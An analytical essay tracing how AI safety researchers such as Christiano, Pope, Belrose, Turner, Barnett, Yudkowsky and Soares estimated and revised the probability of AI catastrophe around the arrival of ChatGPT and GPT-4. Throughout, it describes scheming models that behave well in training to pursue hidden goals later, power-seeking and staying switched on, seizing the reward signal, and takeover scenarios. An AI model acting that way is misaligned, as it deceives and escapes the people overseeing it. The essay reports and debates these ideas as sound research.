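In the 2019 interview, Christiano told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that alignment was "like 10% doominess". He explained that the future is 10% worse in expectation because of humanity's failure to align AI. This is an expected loss, not the probability of an event, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would give the same figure. The estimate covered only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to, so it left out most of people's worries about AI risk. He called the 10% "kind of a random number", but he was sure it was below 50% and thought it would be more than 10%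 if AI arrived soon.

He answered nearly the same question in December 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021). This time he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When the host asked, he said this figure didn't assume that the failure would definitely happen. If he knew that alignment would fail as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of humanity's potential.

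Christiano gave two dated answers to the same question, first 10% and then 10–20%. This is the best evidence in his record of a revision, but it is weak because the second range includes the first number.

Some independent evidence suggests that Christiano became more worried between the two interviews. In his *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, someone asked how the pandemic had changed his view of the world. He replied that he had once given a moderate probability to people becoming exceptionally competent when a crisis was doing them great harm and had everyone's attention, but the response to COVID had been merely typical. He now thought it more likely that an AI disaster would unfold slowly while everyone watched and shouted about it. As a result, he had "more total probability on doom", though he hadn't worked out how much more.

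His confidence in a technical solution didn't fall over the same period, and may have risen. In 2019 he thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance. In the 2021 session he gave a 50% chance of finding a method that looks on paper as if it should just work for powerful machine learning systems. The two estimates are worded differently, and "at least a third" could include a half, so they may not reflect a change. But if he did become more hopeful about the research while losing faith in institutions, the two changes would have partly offset each other in his overall estimate.

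The closest match in the 2023 post is the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build. If such a takeover destroyed everything of value, the expected loss would be 15%, in the middle of his 2021 range. If half the value survived, the loss would be 7.5%, lower than his 2019 answer. Christiano didn't say how much value he expected to survive, so the numbers can't show whether GPT-4 or anything else made him more worried about alignment.

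The 46% is much larger because it includes dangers he had deliberately left out before, though he was already worried about them. In 2021 he told Filan that failed alignment accounted for only a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential. Outside alignment, he was most afraid that humanity might go wrong while working out what it wants. If machines do most of the thinking, people could end up with values they would not otherwise have reached. They would be content with those values, and no outsider would be there to notice the mistake.

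He also pointed out that the total depends on what people blame on AI. If AI compressed centuries of change into a few years, and that period ended in nuclear war, people living through it would probably blame AI, while the AI systems might see it as an ordinary failure of coordination after a long stretch of history. Christiano compared this to asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution.

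### Why he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Christiano explained his 2019 estimate with what he called "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a last chance to escape harm. He thought there might be no serious alignment problem. If there is one, people might cope with it by ordinary trial and error, or solve it on paper beforehand. If they can't solve it, they might decide not to build systems that would destroy everything they value. Even an unaligned AI might not be all that bad.

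He put the odds that a real problem exists at about two to one. Taking that with his one-in-three chance of a solution on paper, and inventing a 50% chance of failure for each of two more saving throws, gives

2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.11.

Christiano didn't do this calculation, and he warned that the saving throws aren't independent. A civilization too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to be too incompetent to hold back. But partial successes can add up, so a rough theoretical understanding, a problem that turns out to be fairly mild and a bit of caution might together be enough even if none would be alone.

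Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe in June 2022, and Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). About half of the reply lists points of agreement. Christiano accepted that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that this could look like a sudden coup. He thought an agreement not to build powerful AI would be very hard to reach. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and COVID had made him less confident.

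Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how much researchers can learn from experiments. Both believed that people have to get alignment right the first time it really matters. Christiano thought researchers could still learn a lot from earlier attempts, and that Yudkowsky often argued as if they could learn nothing useful. Researchers can build small models that fail in the relevant ways, test whether they understand what goes on inside a system, and study in advance whether a system will behave well only to deceive its developers. But nothing forces companies to do this work, because they can sell valuable products without solving alignment. Christiano concluded that the need to succeed the first time makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

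That argument depends on AI improving gradually enough for the experiments to be informative. Christiano expected AI systems to get better at research step by step, much as human researchers do, and to help with alignment before they become catastrophically dangerous. He doubted that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to attack, because training favours systems that do impressive things over ones that hold back. He thought that before any AI could design advanced nanotechnology, other systems would already have done something slightly less impressive.

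The gradual takeoff Christiano expected would still be fast. He told Filan that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour completely obsolete, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only a month. In the question session that spring, Christiano had given perhaps a 25% chance to a faster kind of takeoff, in which the world economy begins a one-year doubling before it has completed a four-year doubling.

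A reader's comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* described how this expectation could fail. Models that learn from human writing may improve predictably, but a method for generating much better training data, as game-playing systems do by playing against themselves, could break that pattern. Systems that could help with alignment might then arrive only shortly before far more capable ones, leaving people much less time to use the help Christiano was counting on.

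He also thought Yudkowsky was too sure that alignment is hard. Like Carlsmith, Yudkowsky compared training an AI to evolution. Christiano preferred to compare it to animal breeding, because developers can choose what to select for and adjust the process as they go. He thought that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and easy to correct would quite likely work across the current range of human behaviour, though it might break down far beyond human ability. He added that society had put very little effort into alignment, so the failure of a few researchers to solve it was weak evidence that nobody could.

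Christiano was not confident that things would go well. In the discussion of his 2023 post, he said he had little sympathy for people who were sure that the risk was real and hard to fix, or sure that it wasn't. Someone who could justify being sure that it was might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, he said, which would bring the total to 44%.

### What the success of RLHF told him

Christiano had helped develop RLHF, so ChatGPT was partly a result of his work. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on the method between 2017 and 2020 against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He based the defence on views about alignment that he had held since 2015 and still held, so ChatGPT evidently hadn't changed them.

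Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. RLHF is a basic version of this. He expected basic versions to run into difficulties, and possibly fail altogether, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and because a system might behave well in training, then turn on people too quickly for them to stop it. Developers would find it hard to assess that second risk beforehand.

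ChatGPT was a poor test of either difficulty, because its users could often tell a good answer from a bad one and it was nowhere near able to seize power. It did show that training on human preferences (RLHF) can make a language model much more useful. But Christiano warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and he didn't think all work on RLHF was automatically worthwhile.

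In the 2021 session he had named three main questions on which safety researchers disagree. One was how far AI systems learn to do what their trainers want, and how far they learn to look good to their trainers in a way that turns dangerous in new situations. Either could produce a polite and helpful chatbot. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that he would become more worried if, despite a modest effort to prevent it, an AI pretended to be nice to betray people later. He also wanted to see whether simple oversight would keep working once systems knew things their overseers didn't.

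He did think RLHF had practical value. In the same session, someone asked which progress in safety research had reduced the risk. Christiano said that if AI suddenly reached a dangerous level, companies would want something like RLHF with the best human evaluations available, and would benefit from having staff who already knew how to use it.

The critics' main worry was that RLHF had made chatbots profitable and so drawn more money into AI, leaving less time to make it safe. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, readers argued over how large this effect was. One thought earlier chatbots had disappointed mainly because the models behind them were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Another thought ChatGPT could plausibly have led to $10 billion of investment. A participant guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, which would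 make the $10 billion 2–5% of the total, with RLHF responsible for only part of that share.

### How much his numbers vary from day to day

Christiano said in the April 2023 post that he gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because he has considered new evidence but usually because he is expressing his beliefs imprecisely. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

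Christiano's answers could vary from 33% to 66%, a fourfold change in odds (from about 1:2 to 2:1), without any change of mind. The difference between his 10% in 2019 and 15%, the middle of his range in 2021, is smaller, a factor of about 1.6 in odds. He had told AI Impacts that his answers varied a lot from day to day compared with any real change in his views over the same time. He also said that he sometimes anchors on numbers he has given before, so two matching answers aren't strong evidence of a stable opinion either.

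His timelines seem to have moved more than his estimates of catastrophe. In the spring of 2021 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would have the world economy doubling every four years by 2040, and put the median date at 2065. That December he told Filan the odds were similar, at about 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a later interview, lists 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The podcast's summary doesn't define the level of AI, but if it is similar, his odds for 2040 had risen from about 25% to 40%. Even this rise may be partly noise, since he deliberately left two of his timeline answers in the 2021 session inconsistent to show readers how stable they were.

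## Pope, Belrose, Turner and Barnett: less worried after seeing language models

ChatGPT didn't change Christiano's view of RLHF, but other researchers thought language models were good news. Between early 2023 and early 2024, Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose, Alex Turner and Matthew Barnett argued that much of the older case for catastrophe didn't fit the AI systems people had learned to build. They gave many reasons to worry less but very few probabilities. Pope put his name to estimates of 5% and later 1%, but these are for different events, so they aren't directly comparable. Turner wrote that he had become more optimistic but didn't say by how much, and Barnett argued mainly that other people should change their minds.

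### Pope's 5%

Pope wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* soon after GPT-4 came out, in response to an interview on the Bankless podcast in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope called himself an alignment "insider" and put his current estimate of doom at around 5%. He didn't define doom, set a deadline or mention an earlier estimate, so we can't tell from the 5% whether language models had changed his mind. But he relied heavily on evidence from modern machine learning.

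Pope mainly criticized the comparison between training an AI and evolution, which Carlsmith and Yudkowsky had both used to argue that an AI may not end up with the goal its developers train it for. He thought the comparison matched the wrong parts. A person's genome is like an AI's training code, because it sets up the learning process. The connections between brain cells, which hold most of what the person learns, are like the AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Evolution changes the genome but has very little direct effect on those connections, so each generation has to learn its values again. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the weights directly, in small steps that improve the network's score.

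Yudkowsky's example was ice cream, which didn't exist when human tastes evolved. He argued that evolution trained humans to want one kind of food and they went on to want another. Pope saw two separate rounds of training. Ancestral humans learned to like gazelle meat because they found it rewarding, and modern humans learn to like ice cream for the same reason. For Pope, the only lesson for developers is not to reward an AI for doing bad things. He admitted that this can be hard, because the reward often comes from another trained model and nobody knows exactly what that model rewards. He also noted that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them value it. An AI that learns from human writing will presumably have a concept of human values.

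Yudkowsky had also described a vast space of possible minds, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the minds people could soon build take up very little of that space, since few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human text. He argued that similar training produces similar networks, citing experiments in which researchers joined parts of separately trained models and the result still worked. In another experiment, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while adjusting only 40.

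Pope expected the easiest goals to teach an AI to be those that people often demonstrate. One of Yudkowsky's test problems was to get an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope thought this was a poor test because nobody has ever raised a child to care only about copying strawberries, and there are almost no examples of people pursuing that goal. Human writing does contain a huge number of examples of people acting on ordinary human values.

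He didn't think computer security was a good model for alignment either. Attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the people using it, so Pope thought a technique that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time was very close to a full solution. He acknowledged that a bad enough failure would make the AI itself an adversary. Yudkowsky worries most about this case, so Pope's argument is reassuring only if such failures are rare or people catch them before the system is powerful.

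Pope expected AI progress to be fast but smooth, without a sudden jump that made existing safety methods useless. He listed eleven alarming-sounding approaches to improving AI, such as letting networks edit their own weights. Most hadn't worked very well. An exception was Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to make its models better behaved.

These objections give reasons to think alignment is easier than Yudkowsky believes, but Pope didn't show how he got from them to 5%. Someone could accept them all and still arrive at 20%, for instance because they expect a government to misuse an obedient AI.

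### From "doom" to extinction

In late 2023 Pope and Belrose started a website called AI Optimists and published the essay "AI is easy to control" there. Steven Byrnes (2023), an alignment researcher who described himself as much more pessimistic, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He reported that Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering".

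If Pope meant the same thing both times, his odds of catastrophe fell by a factor of about five, from 1:19 (5%) to 1:99 (1%). But "doom", unlike extinction, can include losing control of the future while most people survive. Someone who gave 1% to extinction and 4% to other permanent disasters could hold both estimates at once. The second estimate was also joint, and two authors may settle on a figure that neither would have chosen alone. Pope may have changed his mind, but the two estimates don't prove it. Taken alone, the 1% is a first estimate for Belrose rather than a revision.

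Pope and Belrose argued that AIs are "white boxes". Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and gradient descent does this throughout training by working out how each weight contributed to an error. Parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from outside. The closest natural equivalent to gradient descent is the brain's reward system, which changes the connections between brain cells directly. Pope and Belrose thought this system is good at giving people broadly human values, and that developers are in an even stronger position because they can choose the rewards and rerun the training. They also counted jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, as a way to control an AI, though in that case the user has the control.

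They also argued that a model learns human values early. Nearly all human writing contains moral judgments, and even children can pick up the basics of morality, so a network that learns to predict text should learn them well before it can plan a deception. If so, developers would be shaping a system that already has roughly the right concepts and can't yet resist.

Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. He agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of research into how networks work undermined it. He expected that people could work this out eventually, but worried about whether they would do so in time. Their disagreement is partly about what control requires. Gradient descent can correct a mistake that shows up in an AI's score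 without anyone understanding the network. If an AI behaves perfectly in training for the wrong reasons, gradient descent has no error to correct, and someone would have to find the problem by looking inside the network.

Byrnes argued that a person can work out something important about string theory just by lying in bed and thinking, without any new information. If a future AI can do the same, controlling what it sees won't give developers much control over what it comes to believe. The AI might also keep learning after its release, so experiments on an earlier version would be a poor guide to how a later one behaves. Belrose answered that developers could let the AI keep learning during the experiments and see what happens.

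Other readers thought the arguments were reasonable for the models of the time but couldn't support a number as low as 1%. One commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* agreed that people might use fairly capable AIs to help align smarter ones, but wanted a specific plan and an argument that it would work before putting the chance of failure below 1%. This is a strong objection because the 1% has to cover systems much smarter than the people checking them. Evidence that gradient descent controls GPT-4 well applies to those systems only if the same methods keep working or people have time to replace them.

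### Counting the ways an AI could scheme

An AI that schemes behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Many researchers consider this the most dangerous way alignment could fail, because tests wouldn't reveal it. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discussed an argument that training might produce schemers by default. An AI that does well in training because it wants to do what its developers ask needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to behave until it is safe to stop. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

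Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Take a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Researchers trained such a network on 992 problems. The number of ways to get all 992 right and answer the rest however you like is

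19,999^99,999,008,

which has about 430 million digits. In nearly all of these the other answers are almost all wrong. Someone who simply counted would predict that the network would memorize its examples and fail on new ones, but networks trained this way do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

The bad networks are easy to find if someone looks for them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect in training but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. A normally trained network got 98.5% right, although there were bad networks close to the path it took through training. So gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

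Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give all outcomes equal probabilities when they have no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. For example, any event gets a probability of 50% if the only two options are that it happens and that it doesn't.

One could defend the counting argument by counting goals instead of behaviours. That makes sense if an AI has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubted that training would produce such a design, because it would have to preserve skills useful for every possible goal, which is inefficient. They thought an AI's "goal" was mostly a way for people to summarize its behaviour.

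Belrose and Pope gave the example of a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that another model rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expected that if someone made this system much more powerful, it would choose silly plans that happen to get extreme scores, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They did not expect it to do anything it could to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

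They put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". This estimate is narrower than a p(doom) because it excludes AIs that people deliberately train to deceive, human misuse of obedient systems, and any other catastrophe that doesn't require a schemer.

Carlsmith welcomed the challenge in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, writing that if all the arguments for scheming were bogus, this would be very good news and an important reason for him to change his p(doom). But he denied that Belrose and Pope had covered all the main arguments. He preferred a looser version of the counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would not produce it. Belrose and Pope replied that a similarly loose argument for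 memorization had once convinced people and had turned out to be wrong.

One defender of the loose version of the counting argument compared it to guessing where a stranger went for dinner in a town with many Chinese restaurants. The number of restaurants is weak evidence about his tastes, but ignoring it just because a similar guess about his hobbies had been wrong would be odd. On this view, someone who rejects counting still needs another way to choose a probability.

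Evan Hubinger agreed that counting behaviours was a mistake but said that his own argument counted settings of a network's weights instead. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours generally have more settings that produce them. Someone counting settings should therefore expect networks to learn simple rules such as addition, so the memorization example doesn't refute this method. Hubinger thought such a count could still favour schemers. But, as Turner pointed out, Hubinger also accepted that nobody understands the possible settings well enough to do the count properly.

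Byrnes made a similar case in the later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If an AI is clever enough to scheme effectively, nearly every goal it could have will lead it to give the right answers in training, so rewarding right answers can't weed out the bad goals. He accepted that this hardly applied to weaker systems, and that deception takes extra computation because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which counts at least slightly against scheming.

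Another commenter brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead. When the coin appeared somewhere else in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many strange goals also fit those games, and it didn't learn any of them. This is good evidence that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what simple systems learn. It is much weaker evidence about schemers, since an AI that only knows how to play a video game can't work out that it should pretend.

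Belrose and Pope's addition example shows that a bare count of possible behaviours is very weak evidence about what training will produce, but it doesn't establish that scheming has a probability of 0.1%. Without the counting argument, that probability depends on the remaining evidence, and they offered only a short list of positive reasons to expect honest systems. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. Belrose later explained that by "no evidence" they had meant a negligible amount. The debate was still going in May 2026, when a post called *Counting arguments in AI safety* returned to it.

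### What Turner took back

Alex Turner changed his mind more openly than the others. He had spent years proving theorems about why AI systems might seek power. Roughly, he showed that in many settings, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. For instance, a switched-off agent can't do much, so staying on is better for most goals. Other researchers cited this work as mathematical support for instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's 2021 report.

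In March 2024 Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay at length. He described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", named two of his own papers as examples, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours. His theorems were about what most goals would lead an agent to do if it pursued them in the best possible way. He didn't find a mistake in the mathematics, but he no longer thought the theorems were much use for understanding the networks that training produces.

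He blamed much of this on a misunderstanding of reward. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize its reward signal. Bostrom thought the method looked unpromising because such a system would eventually seize control of the signal. Turner answered that in practice the reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the network. A network can become better at getting reward without having reward as its goal, just as people can learn from praise without making it their purpose in life. By then RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning, had become one of the best tools for making AI systems behave. Turner did mention a fairly strong counterargument, that human brains also learn from reward and people often come to care about something close to it.

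Turner wrote that he had reversed the changes these arguments had made to his beliefs and was "now more optimistic". He thought the probability of scheming "plummets substantially" without the counting argument. In the essay, he gave no probability for scheming or catastrophe from before or after he changed his mind.

He also limited what he was retracting. He rejected the claim that making a language model bigger and training it lightly with human feedback could produce a schemer that nobody intended. He said he was not arguing that alignment was easy, and he excluded systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. Carlsmith had estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build systems that plan and act, so this exclusion covers much of what worried him.

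Turner still worried that people might turn language models into agents and tell them to carry out large projects, that competition might push companies to hand over more and more economic decisions to AI, and that states might misuse it. He also worried that wealth and power might collect in decision-making systems that nobody understands, and in the hands of their owners. None of these risks requires an AI to develop a secret goal by accident, so his reasons for optimism don't apply to them. His total estimate should therefore have fallen a lot if scheming had made up most of it, but barely at all if scheming had made up a tenth.

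He also still supported some of the precautions proposed against scheming. He wanted researchers to test for it and governments to have decisive countermeasures ready if an AI was seen seeking power on its own, but he objected to laws that treat this as the likely outcome.

### Did GPT-4 solve a problem MIRI had called hard?

Barnett addressed an older question, whether people could describe human values to a machine at all. He first made his argument in April 2023, and gave the full version that October in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, had long warned that human wishes are too complicated to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to get further from its centre. A machine could grant that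 wish and still leave her burned or dead.

Barnett called this the value identification problem, meaning the problem of producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. He argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it, since the model usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say and gives sensible answers to moral questions. Because it gives these answers openly, developers could ask a later version whether an outcome was good and use the reply to guide another system. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

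Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting it to want the right things. He had stressed how complicated wishes are because a complicated target is harder to put into an AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to set those reliably. He compared celebrating GPT-4's grasp of values to celebrating smoother ball bearings as progress towards a perpetual motion machine, which might well need good bearings but was never held back by the lack of them.

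MIRI's older writing supports Barnett's claim that the institute used to treat specifying values as a serious problem in its own right. Its 2017 research agenda called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he discussed the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He considered the scene fairly realistic, and said the first difficulty was that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4 would be very unlikely to misunderstand Mickey in that way.

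But Yudkowsky's distinction predated GPT-4. The same 2017 agenda warned that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals might still not pursue them. In his June 2022 list, months before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote that by alignment he meant getting a powerful AI that wouldn't kill everyone, not getting AIs to argue well about moral dilemmas. He thought even an AI that wouldn't kill everyone was more than current techniques could deliver.

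MIRI's researchers had described two hard problems, specifying human values and making an AI care about them, and GPT-4 was evidence of progress on the first. How much this should change someone's estimate depends on how hard they thought each problem was. Suppose a pessimist gave people a 50% chance of specifying human values and, if they managed that, a 4% chance of making an AI care about them. If both are necessary, the chance of success is 2%. If this person decided after seeing GPT-4 that the specification problem was completely solved, their probability of catastrophe would only fall from 98% to 96%. For someone who had given each problem a 50% chance, it would fall from 75% to 50%. The MIRI researchers didn't attach probabilities to the two problems in the passages Barnett quoted, so we can't tell from them how much the researchers should have changed their estimates.

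Their critics had a stronger point about timing. One of them said that Yudkowsky used to expect AIs to understand human concepts only shortly before they became superintelligent, too late for anyone to use that understanding. A colleague of Yudkowsky's conceded that they both hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early, and that this had changed some of their views about AI. The colleague didn't accept that these abilities made alignment much easier, and asked for a concrete way to use them. A critic suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary language, so that people could read their thoughts. MIRI had already shown interest in this kind of research, but considered it a small opportunity, not the solution to a major part of the problem.

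Commenters also disagreed about whether a model's good moral judgment could guide a more powerful system. One commenter gave a deliberately simplified summary of Barnett's side, in which developers now have a very short description of human values, "ask GPT what is good." Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. A sceptic replied that "phone a random person and ask them" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone would be slower than a superintelligence and would lack the context for its decisions, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information. That would remove some practical obstacles but leave open whether the rest of the system acts on the model's advice, and whether the advice stays sensible when something very capable searches for plans the model will approve.

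Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agreed with MIRI, thought that current language models do care about people's preferences in some sense. His question was whether much more powerful models would still do so under pressure, without also caring about other things. He said he would change his mind if developers could build a model that resists jailbreaks without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. A commenter on MIRI's side thought recent history was bad news overall, because deep learning produces systems that nobody understands. The commenter saw this as a large reason for pessimism and the success of language models as only a small reason for hope.

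Barnett didn't give a probability of catastrophe in the October post. In the discussion, he said he was uncertain whether it would be hard to make an AI care about human values, and that there wasn't strong evidence either way. His position was more modest than the 1% estimate Pope and Belrose published weeks later.

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for failing to provide evidence as strong as the claim in its title. The three had a commercial interest in the question, since they had founded an AI company, Mechanize, and were responding to critics who said its work would destroy the world. They still thought safety research was necessary, but they expected it to succeed.

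## Yudkowsky and Soares: near-certain catastrophe before and after GPT-4

Barnett thought GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers somewhat less pessimistic, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still expected a catastrophe. They had published their main reasons by June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT came out, so neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 could have caused their pessimism. Those reasons also explain why polite, helpful chatbots did little to reduce it.

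### Strong statements, few numbers

Yudkowsky has rarely given a probability of AI catastrophe. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wanted people to improve humanity's odds where they could, even if they didn't believe they would succeed. Because of the date, some readers weren't sure whether he meant it. A colleague replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both approved, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. The colleague also explained that the post's mention of a 0% chance of survival was loose wording, not an estimate. Five MIRI researchers who answered a survey in 2021 put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

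On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI ruin*, a long list of the ways he expected attempts at alignment to fail. It gives no overall probability, but he set a low bar for success. He would accept a very powerful AI that could do one enormous and useful job with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought that anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. On this view, a developer either has a method that works or almost certainly kills everyone, so an estimate of 40% would mostly reflect uncertainty about which of these is true.

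Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he argued that they have no such textbook and won't survive their first serious mistake.

In early 2023 the hosts of Bankless introduced their interview with Yudkowsky by saying that superintelligent AI would "almost certainly" mean the end of humanity. In a follow-up session, according to Bankless' *Transcript*, they asked him why an AI wouldn't simply leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky answered that it could colonize the universe slightly sooner by first using up all the easily accessible energy on Earth's surface. He agreed that an AI would only need to care about people a tiny bit to spare them. Christiano was relying on that small amount of care when he guessed that most people would survive about half of all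 AI takeovers, but Yudkowsky didn't expect AI systems to care even that much.

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger. He said the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current circumstances was that everyone on Earth would die. The article gives no percentage. "Most likely" alone could mean 51%, but he also called this outcome "the obvious thing that would happen", which suggests he thought it more probable than that.

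That prediction also depends on somebody building the AI. Yudkowsky dropped the condition two days later, writing in an addendum to the article that he expected everyone to die. He had called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training large models, enforced by airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary, and he didn't expect governments to adopt it.

Fast Company reported the figure usually given for Yudkowsky, above 95%, in December 2023. It does not appear in the TIME article, though a reader could easily assume it does because Torres, a philosopher writing about extinction from superintelligent AI, gives the same figure immediately before quoting that article.

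### Soares's reply to Carlsmith

Soares, who was MIRI's executive director at the time, did publish numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) praised Carlsmith's reasoning but thought his 5% estimate was much too low. He started with Carlsmith's shorter, three-step version of the argument. He gave 85% to dangerous systems becoming possible by 2070, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 95% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%, which he considered "a bit too low". He then made quick guesses for the six-step version.

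| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure as a multiple of Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
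| This grows into a permanent loss of human control | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.1 |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 13 |

Soares had expected the longer version to lower his estimate because of the multiple-stage fallacy, and it did, from 77% to 69%.

Carlsmith and Soares differed most about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could recover from a very damaging failure. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's probabilities on these two questions alone, his overall probability of catastrophe would have risen from 5% to 27%. If he had adopted only Soares's timelines, it would have stayed below 7%.

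Soares's total still depended heavily on timelines, because most of his remaining hope was that AI would take longer than he expected. His three-step estimate comes to 90% if the dangerous systems exist by 2070. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's "above 95%" than Soares's total of 77% is, so the published numbers don't show a large disagreement between the two researchers.

He gave several reasons for expecting the technology by 2070. He thought AI had plausibly come more than half of the way since 1970. Fifteen years earlier, experts had dismissed the idea that human-level AI was close by pointing to things computers couldn't do, such as recognizing images or playing Go well. Computers could now do most of those things, and people struggled to name clear replacements. He said he wouldn't be entitled to feel shocked if someone got there in two years. Carlsmith agreed with some of this but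 compared AI to emulating a human brain in a computer, a goal that may still be less than halfway complete after more than fifty years of impressive progress in neuroscience.

Soares's 100% for incentives partly reflects his broader idea of planning. He argued that an AI able to design a microscopic machine for a particular job must already be focused on real-world outcomes, and he was willing to call that planning. Carlsmith wondered whether a system could do such work rigidly, as squirrels store nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it. Soares agreed that if this were possible, it would be the best way known to save the world, but he didn't expect it to work.

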